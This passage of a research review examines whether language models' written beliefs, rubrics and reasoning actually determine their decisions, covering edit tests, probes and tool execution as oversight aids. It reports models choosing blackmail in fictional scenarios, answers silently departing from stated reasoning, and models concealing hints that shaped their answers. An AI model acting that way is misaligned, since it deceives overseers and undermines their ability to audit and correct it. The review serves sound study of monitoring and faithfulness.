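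In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced each model's forecasts with uniform probabilities, using a version of the system that drew fewer samples. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Gemini 1.5's fell from 47.5% to 45.8%, and Claude 3's from 40.8% to 32.5%. For two of the three models, most of the benefit came from ranking the outcomes rather than estimating their probabilities. An auditor who corrected GPT-4's probabilities would usually have left the recommendation unchanged.

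The rankings are harder to audit. In the full version, a choice among seven fruits depends on 448 ranked pairs of a fruit and a scenario. In a sample, the researchers' own preferences matched GPT-4's 70.4% of the time and one another's 77.5% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4's preferences were reasonable, but a farmer would struggle to check them all.

### Later systems

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sampled scenarios with a table. The model lists the options and their relevant attributes, rates each option on each attribute and assigns weights to the attributes. It then drops attributes with low weights and chooses the option with the highest total weighted rating. This table is much easier to read than hundreds of ranked pairs.

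Chen and colleagues tested it on the same fruit and stock problems. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The GPT-4 results for DeLLMa come from the original paper.

| Method | GPT-4, fruit | GPT-4, stocks | GPT-4o, fruit | GPT-4o, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.8 | 26.7 |
| Chain of thought | 38.3 | 23.3 | 56.7 | 24.2 |
| DeLLMa, full rankings | 70.0 | 61.7 | 27.5 | 34.2 |
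| DeLLMa, top-ranked outcome only | 66.7 | 62.5 | 44.2 | 26.7 |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 64.7 |

With GPT-4o, a newer model, both versions of DeLLMa did worse than a direct answer on the fruit problems. On the stock problems, only the full-rankings version still did better, and by much less than before. Either the method depends heavily on the model and its settings, or the rerun differed from the original in some important way. Either way, an institution couldn't assume that a tree-writing system validated on one model would keep working after an upgrade.

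The model can also favor an option through DecisionFlow's weights. Most scoring systems give an attribute the same weight for every option, but DecisionFlow lets the model set a separate weight for each combination of option and attribute. If two treatments both score 0.8 for speed, but the model gives speed a weight of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, the first gets 0.72 points for speed and the second gets 0.40. A reviewer should look for such differences before checking the totals.

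Three annotators who checked 80 of DecisionFlow's cases step by step found the most errors in the scoring and filtering of attributes. In another published error, the model had to choose between two emergency patients. It calculated totals of 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then labeled the second optimal. Using ordinary software to compare the totals would have prevented this mistake, though it couldn't have corrected a bad weight.

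*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) uses an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and values. The only decision in the diagram is the language model's answer. The user writes a utility function, and the model looks for the answer with the highest expected utility by estimating one variable at a time. This makes the user's goals explicit, but it works only for utility functions that can be written as sums and products of separate variables. The model also does the search itself, so the formula specifies which answer it should choose but doesn't guarantee that it will choose that answer.

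### Whether models follow their own probabilities

In all these systems, the model writes down a belief, and a rule turns the belief into a decision. The same model can also make the decision directly, as an agent that orders tests or approves payments. An overseer can use the tree to predict how the model will behave in that role only if the model acts on the beliefs it writes down.

The simplest test gives a model the cost of each possible mistake, asks for a probability and a decision, and checks whether the decision follows from the probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine and finance. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of the nine courses taken so far. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops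 out costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it estimates that the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The researchers combined each case with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, such as in terms of bets or insurance.

When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Written reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the rate for the other three was still 15% to 50%. The probabilities also changed when the researchers added the costs, although the evidence about the student or patient was the same. Without written reasoning, this shift averaged 16 to 24 percentage points after the researchers allowed for random variation. A shift that large could move a patient in the treatment example from well below the threshold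 to well above it.

The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action that followed from them. This helped, even on subjects outside the training data. But when a model was given a new type of payoff description and answered without reasoning, it still chose the wrong action in 16% to 43% of cases. The models had apparently learned to apply the rule mostly when the wording was familiar. A program that receives the probability and the two costs as numbers doesn't depend on wording.

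Another experiment removed one or both costs and replaced them with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention takes, so that no decision followed from the evidence. The untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases when they answered without reasoning. A decision tree would show a missing cost as an empty field, but if the model also fills in the values, it may invent a cost, and the finished tree will look complete.

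Other models have done better in a different setting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of contracts and asked how likely they were to succeed at each one. Their choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they reported. The researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices, so the test was easier to pass than one that required models to follow costs set by someone else.

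### What choices reveal that stated probabilities leave out

Real files rarely record how serious each mistake would be, which makes a model's choices harder to interpret. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. A model that decides to wait may have assigned a 25% chance that the patient is ill and used the original scores. It may instead have assigned a 35% chance but treated a missed illness as less serious.

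*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test the stated belief without knowing the model's values. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis should add no further information. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only half of them as ill, and 45% of that half turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the others. The stated probability is well calibrated, because 30% of the whole group are ill. But the model evidently distinguished between the two halves when it made its diagnoses, and its stated probability didn't reflect this.

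The researchers applied the test to four diagnosis tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave a probability in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the patient as having the condition or not, or deferred the decision. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

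All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. The researchers trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's choice, to measure how much information the probabilities left out. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were uncertain enough to be consistent with no reduction.

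The models were generally more likely to choose actions that suit an ill patient when they stated a higher probability of illness, as they should be. This pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, the results were compatible with it in six, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it. For the better models, the stated probability was therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their decisions. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

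### One belief behind many answers

A decision tree contains one probability for each event, but a model can answer many questions about the same event. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single underlying number could explain all of a model's answers. They collected 16 outputs per case, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

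Each set of 16 contained one numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit instructions in three equivalent forms. For example, the instruction could be to act if the probability is above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. All three should lead to the same decision.

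Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and that every answer depends on it in a simple way. They estimated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

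The stated probability alone came close to the best estimate of the hidden number, which is encouraging for an overseer. In the best models, it achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also behaved similarly whichever form the instructions took. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet.

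This result is more encouraging than the diagnosis tests seemed, but the two are compatible because a stated probability can predict most of a model's choices and still leave out some of what the model inferred about the patient. The models also differ, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, is newer than any in the diagnosis tests.

Predicting a model's choice is easier than explaining it. A stated probability may predict a decision without either one affecting the other, because both depend on something else inside the model. Similarly, a thermometer reading predicts whether people will wear coats, but changing the reading wouldn't make anyone warmer.

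The belief can also differ from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces. If one run of a model fills in a decision tree and another run makes the decision, the tree may show a belief that the second run never reached. Taking the tree, the reasoning and the action from the same run avoids this.

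### How beliefs turn into actions inside a model

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its answers. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, which it could see in full at each step. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and trained simple programs, known as probes, to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activations. They also used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position.

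The best move can be calculated from a belief and a set of values, as in a decision tree. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by making its actual move instead. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in writing to 0.268 afterwards, so the moves fitted the estimated beliefs and values better.

The probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning seems to have improved the step from belief to action rather than the belief itself. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the researchers estimated the values separately before and after reasoning. The values estimated before reasoning predicted 29.2% of new moves and those estimated afterwards predicted 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the values were better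 estimated.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model as it reasoned and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning text announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Changes of preference rarely coincided with corrected beliefs. The accuracy of the model's reports about its situation changed alongside only 14 of 682 changes of preference. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and still walked into it.

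A model that writes a decision tree near the end of its reasoning may already have chosen an action, and the tree's entries could then be a justification for that choice. The study tested only one small model in a very simple grid environment, so this might happen less often with other models or in other environments.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the action a model recommends, the policy that gives each option a probability, and the belief behind that policy. A correct answer can conceal these distinctions. The models in the study recommended flights to a user with unknown preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights and learned which one the user chose. The researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate the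 ideal belief about the user's preferences at each point.

Two versions of Gemma 2 9B differed only in their training. One learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other learned from the flights users actually chose. The model trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. Training on users' actual choices was probably less effective because the evidence early in a conversation was not enough to infer them, while the assistant's recommendation was always the best guess available. The model trained on recommendations also made more sensible mistakes, usually giving more weight to the assistant's second choice than to its third.

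The researchers then tested whether the beliefs affected the recommendations. They inserted a different belief into each model's internal activations and checked whether its recommendation changed only when the new belief required it to, and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. The other model still contained useful information about the user. When the researchers read its beliefs with probes and had software calculate the expected utilities, its agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 69% to 78%. The same procedure raised the Bayesian model's agreement only from 84% to 86%, since that model already made good use of its beliefs.

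This supports calculating expected utility outside the model, especially for models that use their own information poorly. But Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the probes on the ideal assistant's beliefs, so some of the improvement may come from the probes. Yamin and colleagues raise the same objection to probes in their diagnosis paper, noting that the labels bring in outside information. An ordinary scaffold uses the probabilities a model writes, which may be less accurate than what a probe can find.

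### A negotiator with a readable belief

In the negotiation system BOND, a model learns to write down its beliefs next to its actions. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, used a collection of negotiations in which campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper secretly ranks the three items in one of six possible orders. A package is worth five points to a camper who ranks that item first, four if second and three if last.

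The researchers first built a "teacher" that works like a scaffold. A language model scores how well the conversation fits each of the six rankings, and software turns the scores into probabilities. For every possible division of the packages, a planner then adds the negotiator's own points to the other camper's expected points. If water has a 70% chance of being the other camper's first choice, a 20% chance of being second and a 10% chance of being last, a package of it is worth an expected 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.6 points to that camper.

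They then trained a "student" with 8 billion parameters to imitate the teacher. On each turn, it writes the six probabilities, its intended action and its message. On 1,054 turns from 150 new conversations, its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.114. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Equal probabilities for all six rankings would score 0.139. A model with 70 billion parameters, which reasoned in writing but had no special training, scored 0.194. The larger model was better at deciding when to accept an offer, with an F1 of 0.947 to the student's 0.908.

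The researchers' method of measuring the larger model's beliefs probably exaggerates its disadvantage. They asked it for a ranking five times and used the share of votes as the probability. Five votes can only produce multiples of 20%, and five identical votes count as complete certainty, even though the model may have been less certain.

The student's written beliefs made its mistakes easier to classify. Cui and Lin selected 181 turns that involved a decision and compared the student's action with the one the planner would have chosen using the student's own probabilities.

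| Student's most probable ranking | Action matches the planner | Action differs from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

In one conversation, the student correctly inferred that the other camper wanted water most, then firewood, then food. It still rejected a deal that both the planner and the human negotiator would have accepted, so an overseer can see that the mistake was in the choice rather than the belief.

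But the student's actions differed from the planner's on 105 of the 181 turns (58%), and the rate was nearly the same whether the student's belief was right or wrong. When the researchers replaced the written probabilities with the correct ranking before the student chose its action, the action or offer changed on only 1.5% of turns. Cui and Lin conclude that the student had learned to produce beliefs and actions through parallel pathways. The teacher's planner has to use the probabilities to choose an action, but training on the teacher's outputs taught the student to produce both without connecting them.

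### Relying on the tree or on the model

A decision tree can therefore be a sound way to make decisions and still poorly describe how the model itself chooses. Suppose a hospital's software recommends treatment because the model put the probability of illness at 35%, but the model would have chosen to wait if asked to decide directly. The recommendation may still be right, because if the doctors accept that probability and the four scores, treating has an expected score of 77 and waiting has 72.

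The hospital would be wrong to take the tree as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. If it later let the model schedule treatments as an agent, it couldn't assume that the model would schedule them for patients above 30%. It would have to test the agent's own decisions, preferably with the same costs described in several ways. Of the models Smolin and Wilder tested, the strongest would probably have passed, but the weaker ones might have treated fewer patients because the wording changed.

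A disagreement between the tree and the model's direct choice can flag a case for review, just as a disagreement between direct and calculated probabilities can. The tree isn't necessarily better, because the diagnosis tests showed that choices can reflect evidence that the stated probability leaves out. But the direct choice may also reflect different values or a misreading of the costs, so a doctor would have to read the file to decide between them.

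## Testing whether the answer changes when the structure is edited

When Cui and Lin replaced their negotiator's written belief with the correct one, the negotiator's action almost never changed. Somov and colleagues ran such edit tests on a much larger scale, with four kinds of structure and 12 models.

### How the test works

They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer, so each edit has exactly one correct result:

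- Chemistry grading (1,233 cases). The model marks the items of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
- Fact-checking (178 cases). The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict, "supported" or "refuted".
- Table checking (1,252 cases). The model translates a statement about a table into a formal query and states whether the query comes out true.
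- Code tracing (788 cases). The model lists the values of a short program's variables line by line and then gives the program's output.

The model first fills in the structure and answers. The researchers then compare its structure with the correct one from the dataset. They introduce an error if the model's structure is correct and replace it with the correct one otherwise. They then show the model the same question, followed by the edited structure as if the model had written it. The text ends with "Final grade:" or a similar label, so the model only has to write the answer.

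One exam question asks why removing each successive electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, correctly marked seven of the eight rubric items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of those seven marks to false, for the item on whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The model then gave a grade of 6, as the rule requires.

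The model gave a second student a 6 when the student deserved a 2. When the researchers corrected the marks, the model gave a 2. The paper describes the model's original marks as supporting a 6, but only four of them are true. In this case, the model followed the researchers' rubric better than its own.

Somov and colleagues measure self-consistency as the share of cases in which the original answer matches the model's own structure. Their strict measure also requires the answer given after the edit to match the edited structure. The difference between the two measures is the share of cases in which the model seemed to use its structure but didn't follow the edit. The second student's case fails both because the original grade didn't match the model's marks.

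Failures are easier to identify under a fixed rule, such as a rubric, than in free-form reasoning. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a reasoning step as faithful only if altering it changes the final answer. But altering a redundant step should not change the answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't always indicate a failure. With a rubric, researchers know in advance what each edit should do.

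### Results on the four tasks

The 12 models were all open and had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The table gives averages over all of them, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Task | Answer matches own structure | Answer matches edited structure | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
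| Table checking | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Code tracing | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The paper's summary reports a gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks. For fact-checking, it gives an average self-consistency of 0.72 and an average strict score of 0.49. These averages match the detailed results only if they exclude the largest model, Qwen3-235B, which did badly on fact-checking.

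The small gap for table checking isn't reassuring, because the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time, which left few cases in which an edit could expose a difference.

The gap is also a flawed measure of dependence because it includes arithmetic mistakes. Suppose a model relies entirely on its rubric but miscounts the true items 30% of the time. It would match its own rubric in 70% of cases and both rubrics in 49%, a gap of 21 points. Comparing the first two columns of the table avoids this problem, since such a model would match the edited rubric as often as its own.

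On chemistry grading, the larger models came close to that pattern. Qwen3-235B matched its own marks in 83% of cases and the edited marks in 83%. If it had miscounted at random, it would have matched both in 69% of cases, and it matched both in 70%. Its 13-point gap may therefore have nothing to do with ignoring the rubric.

Code tracing gave the opposite result. The same model's answers matched the traces it wrote in 74% of cases but the edited ones in only 17%. Among the Qwen models, the gap was 13 points for the smallest and 58 for the largest. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out a program's output directly from the code, so they don't need the trace. The rubric defines the chemistry grade, and a model has to count the marks to get it. Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern in free-form reasoning.

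Models could often judge the fact-checking claims directly too. Their average accuracy was 0.82 without a checklist and only about 0.6 with one. The task's instructions may also have contributed to the gap. They require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify how to combine the answers, so the model must infer the rule from a few worked examples. A "yes" may support the claim on one question and refute it on another.

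### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

In one of the code examples, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should show 4 and the output should be 8. The researchers changed the 4 to a 7, so a model that follows the trace should answer 14. But the model can still read the program, and the test counts an answer of 8 as unfaithful even though 8 is the program's correct output.

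Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, are good at recovering from errors inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps or made-up facts into the reasoning of nine open models on 600 math problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer in most of their attempts, and the larger ones recovered more reliably. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" often preceded the recovery. An edit test would count these recoveries as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

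Unnatural edits can also make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took fictional scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. This is probably less of a problem for rubrics, because the model could have written the changed "true" or "false" itself.

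A model might also behave differently because it suspects tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent reasoning models detect such changes with very modest accuracy. But a model can correct a mistake without suspecting that someone else put it there.

Hiding the input is a good way to separate these possibilities. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* with causal graphs, which have the same form as the graph of a Bayesian network. In each problem, the model gets a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim has to be true, such as that A and C have a common effect. Several graphs usually fit the same facts, so the model first writes a summary graph, with an arrow where the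 direction is the same in all of these graphs and a plain line where it differs. It then uses the summary to answer the question.

The researchers replaced the model's graph with another valid one that made the opposite answer correct. The open model Qwen3.5-27B switched to the new answer in 90.1% of cases when they hid the original problem, but in only 28.1% when they left it visible. The model could read the graph and apply the rule, so a lack of ability can't explain the lower rate. It seems to have relied on the original problem, which contradicted the new graph.

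The model still scored higher when it wrote the graph first (an F1 of 86.5 out of 100) than when it was given detailed instructions and answered directly (77.5). A structure can therefore improve a model's answers without guaranteeing that they follow from it.

An overseer needs that binding most when the structure and the file disagree. Suppose an official learns by phone that an applicant's contribution record is wrong and corrects the entry in the structure. The file still contains the old record, so a model that rereads the file to catch bad edits may treat this correction as a mistake and undo it.

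### Corrections and introduced errors

Somov and colleagues found that the models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was largest for chemistry grading and table checking, and smallest for fact-checking. This is a problem for oversight, because a reviewer's mistakes would take effect more reliably than their corrections.

However, the comparison involves different cases, because the researchers could introduce errors only where the model had filled in the structure correctly and make corrections only where it hadn't. The second group probably contains harder cases. A model that misread a student's answer when filling in the rubric may misread it again when grading, even when given the correct marks. Corrections can also involve more changes, as with the second student's rubric, which needed two changed marks while the first student's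 needed one. A fairer test would make both kinds of edit to the same case, by correcting the second student's marks and then putting the model's errors back.

The results from causal graphs are somewhat more encouraging. On a fixed subset of problems, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues replaced the model's graphs with correct ones, which removed most of its remaining errors. But this worked mainly because the model had failed to produce a usable graph for many of those problems, so it often had no earlier mistake to repeat.

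### Stronger instructions and training

Somov and colleagues then tried to make models follow the edits. They first told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that it took priority over the original input. In a stronger version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the models to follow it even against common sense.

The effect depended on the model and the task. With the strongest wording, Qwen3 8B's strict score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on chemistry grading but rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on fact-checking. Some larger models improved a lot on fact-checking, with Qwen3 32B rising from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75.

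Qwen3-235B's strict score on fact-checking fell to 0.01, and its accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so its answers probably no longer fit the format the scoring program expected. On code tracing, the instructions barely changed the model's strict score, which stayed at about 0.15.

The second remedy was preference training. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer responses that followed an edit to the structure over responses that kept the original answer. The table gives strict scores before and after training.

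| Task | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table checking | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Code tracing | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Training raised Qwen's fact-checking accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but Qwen followed edits no better than before. An institution that checked only whether the verdicts were right and agreed with the checklists would have concluded that the training had worked and missed this failure.

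### Passing the structure to a tool

The third remedy was external execution, which for a rubric means that the model passes its marks to a tool as a list such as "[True, False, True]" and the tool counts the true items. Somov and colleagues tested eight models this way, and most of the remaining gaps were below 0.03. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, Gemma 2 2B with a gap of 0.26 and Falcon 3 3B with 0.18. The chart for this experiment shows larger starting gaps for some models than the main results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

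Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule, not from bypassing the structure. For code tracing, however, they conclude that the models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool prevented this. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tool both takes over the calculation and removes the model's chance to answer from the input.

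It also sets the model a much easier task. After an edit, the prompt contains the new marks and ends at "Final tool call:", and the model has to repeat the marks as a list. A gap near zero shows that it copied them correctly. Ordinary software could read the marks from the edited rubric without giving the model a chance to change them. Either way, the grade follows from the rubric, but this doesn't show that the model based its own judgment of the student on the rubric.

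With the tool, average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on table checking, from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code tracing, and hardly changed on chemistry grading. A model that states its own answer can be right even if its query or trace is faulty. With the tool, the fault carries over into the answer, and a badly written call can fail altogether. Some institutions might accept the lower accuracy because a reviewer can at least find the fault in the structure and fix it.

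Another way to make a structure affect the answer is to limit the model's options. In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave models a graph of what each player knew and believed in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They tested the graph in a situation that requires reasoning about what a partner thinks the player knows. A weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, chose the right move 80% of the time with a correct graph, 10% with no graph and 4% with a false one. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about 20% of the time, whatever the graph contained.

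The stronger model always chose correctly when it had to pick from a shortlist of three moves that a planner had drawn up using the graph. Llama 3.1 70B saw a similar shortlist but was free to choose another move, and it rejected the correct recommendation in 18 of 20 trials. These samples are small, but they show that results can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to overrule the structure.

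### What a followed edit does and doesn't prove

Even if a model changes its answer to match an edited structure without using a tool, it may not have based its original answer on that structure. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests what happens when a model's free-form reasoning is deleted or replaced with incorrect reasoning. Deleting the reasoning changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 model-task combinations. Replacing it changed the answer more often. On a task about spotting anachronisms, incorrect reasoning changed the answer more than half the time for every model, even though reasoning had improved accuracy least on that task.

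Those models didn't need the reasoning to answer, yet they followed misleading reasoning when given it. The same could happen with a rubric. A model might choose a grade of 7 from its impression of the student's answer, mark seven rubric items true to match, and still give 6 when a researcher changes one to false. The edit test would show that the rubric can influence the grade, which is what a reviewer needs to correct the grade, but not that the rubric explains the original 7.

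Deleting the structure and asking again would help to tell these cases apart. If the model still gives 7 without any marks, it probably didn't need the rubric to reach the original grade. Both tests are worth running in an audit, since editing the structure measures whether a reviewer can change the decision, and deleting it gives some indication of where the decision came from.

### Edit tests on reasoning models

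Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, and the models had to answer immediately after an edit. A model that can reason before answering might count the marks correctly, or its reasoning might lead it to disregard them. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models, but on free-form reasoning rather than fixed structures.

They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in areas ranging from code and mathematics to legal decisions. They inserted the argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model has to meet three conditions:

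- Its original output keeps to one position from the reasoning to the answer.
- Its new output does too, unless it explains a change of position by pointing out the flaw.
- The inserted argument changes either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% of its outputs counted as faithful, compared with 28% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 26% for Mistral's Magistral-Small. Without an inserted argument, Qwen3-32B kept to one position in 99% of its outputs, so agreement in ordinary use again gave too favorable an impression.

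Many failures were silent corrections, in which a model dropped the flawed argument and gave a different answer without explaining why. An official reading the model's output would find reasons for refusing an application, followed by a decision to grant it. The decision might well be right, but the official couldn't tell what it was based on.

Scores were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal decisions (70%). The third condition may explain part of this difference. If it is applied literally, a model fails when it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. In more than half of the failures on code and mathematics, the inserted argument changed neither the conclusion nor the answer. In these cases, some models may have ignored the argument, but others may have given good reasons for rejecting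 it.

Training affected the score more consistently than model size did. In the two model families where Han, Lee and Do could compare versions, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers, so a model isn't penalized for reaching one in a way that doesn't match its written reasoning. Larger models did better in the Qwen family and worse in the gpt-oss family.

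Closed models are hard to test because companies generally don't let outsiders write into a model's reasoning. As a substitute, Han, Lee and Do presented the flawed argument in the mathematics problems as an earlier message from the model and asked it to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%, but GPT-5.1 often criticized the argument as the user's, so the researchers left both results out of their main comparison. Asking a model what influenced its answer is not a reliable substitute either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning and then asked the models to explain the resulting changes in their answers. The models generally didn't disclose the hints.

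A structure in ordinary text is easier to edit than hidden reasoning. The causal-graph system sends the model's graph back to it in a separate message before it answers, so an institution could edit the graph at that point even with a closed model. The published edit test used only Qwen3.5-27B. None of these tests included the most capable models of late 2026, and the code-tracing results suggest these models might follow edits less often on tasks they can solve directly.

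### Editing a probability

Most of these experiments changed true-or-false marks, variable values or arrows. Cui and Lin's negotiation test replaced written probabilities, but no published test seems to have changed individual entries in a Bayesian network's probability tables and compared a model's answer with the one recalculated from the edited network. Such a test would need to be scored differently, because a model can adjust its answer only partly when a probability changes.

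In the benefit example, lowering the probability of sufficient contributions from 0.9 to 0.5 should reduce the probability of eligibility from 0.648 to 0.36. Suppose a model that states the result itself goes only from 0.65 to 0.55, about a third of the expected change. This answer would fail a test that required the exact result and pass one that checked only the direction, so reporting the fraction is more informative than either test.

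The test should also include an edit that ought to have no effect. One example is raising the probability that someone in work has no regular income, before the office has confirmed any of the facts. If the model's answer changes, it is reacting to the changed number rather than applying the rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar control when they inserted beliefs into a model's internal activations. A random change of the same kind hardly affected the recommendation, so the inserted belief must have caused the effect. Repeating the question without an edit would show how much the answer varies on its own.

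Running all these tests with the applicant's file hidden would show whether the model can do the calculation, and repeating them with the file visible would show whether it still does so when it could answer from the file instead. None of these edits would explain why the model wrote 0.9 for the contributions. To investigate that, researchers have to change something in the file, such as the applicant's surname, and see whether the model fills in the structure differently.

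## Running the calculation outside the language model

In most of the edit tests, the language model could disregard the structure because it wrote the final answer itself. BIRD and ArgLLMs prevent this by having software apply a formula that the designers chose. In other systems, the model also writes the combination rule, by translating the problem into a program or a set of logical formulas. Separate software, called a solver, then works out the answer. Researchers call these systems neurosymbolic because they combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

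### From a question to a program

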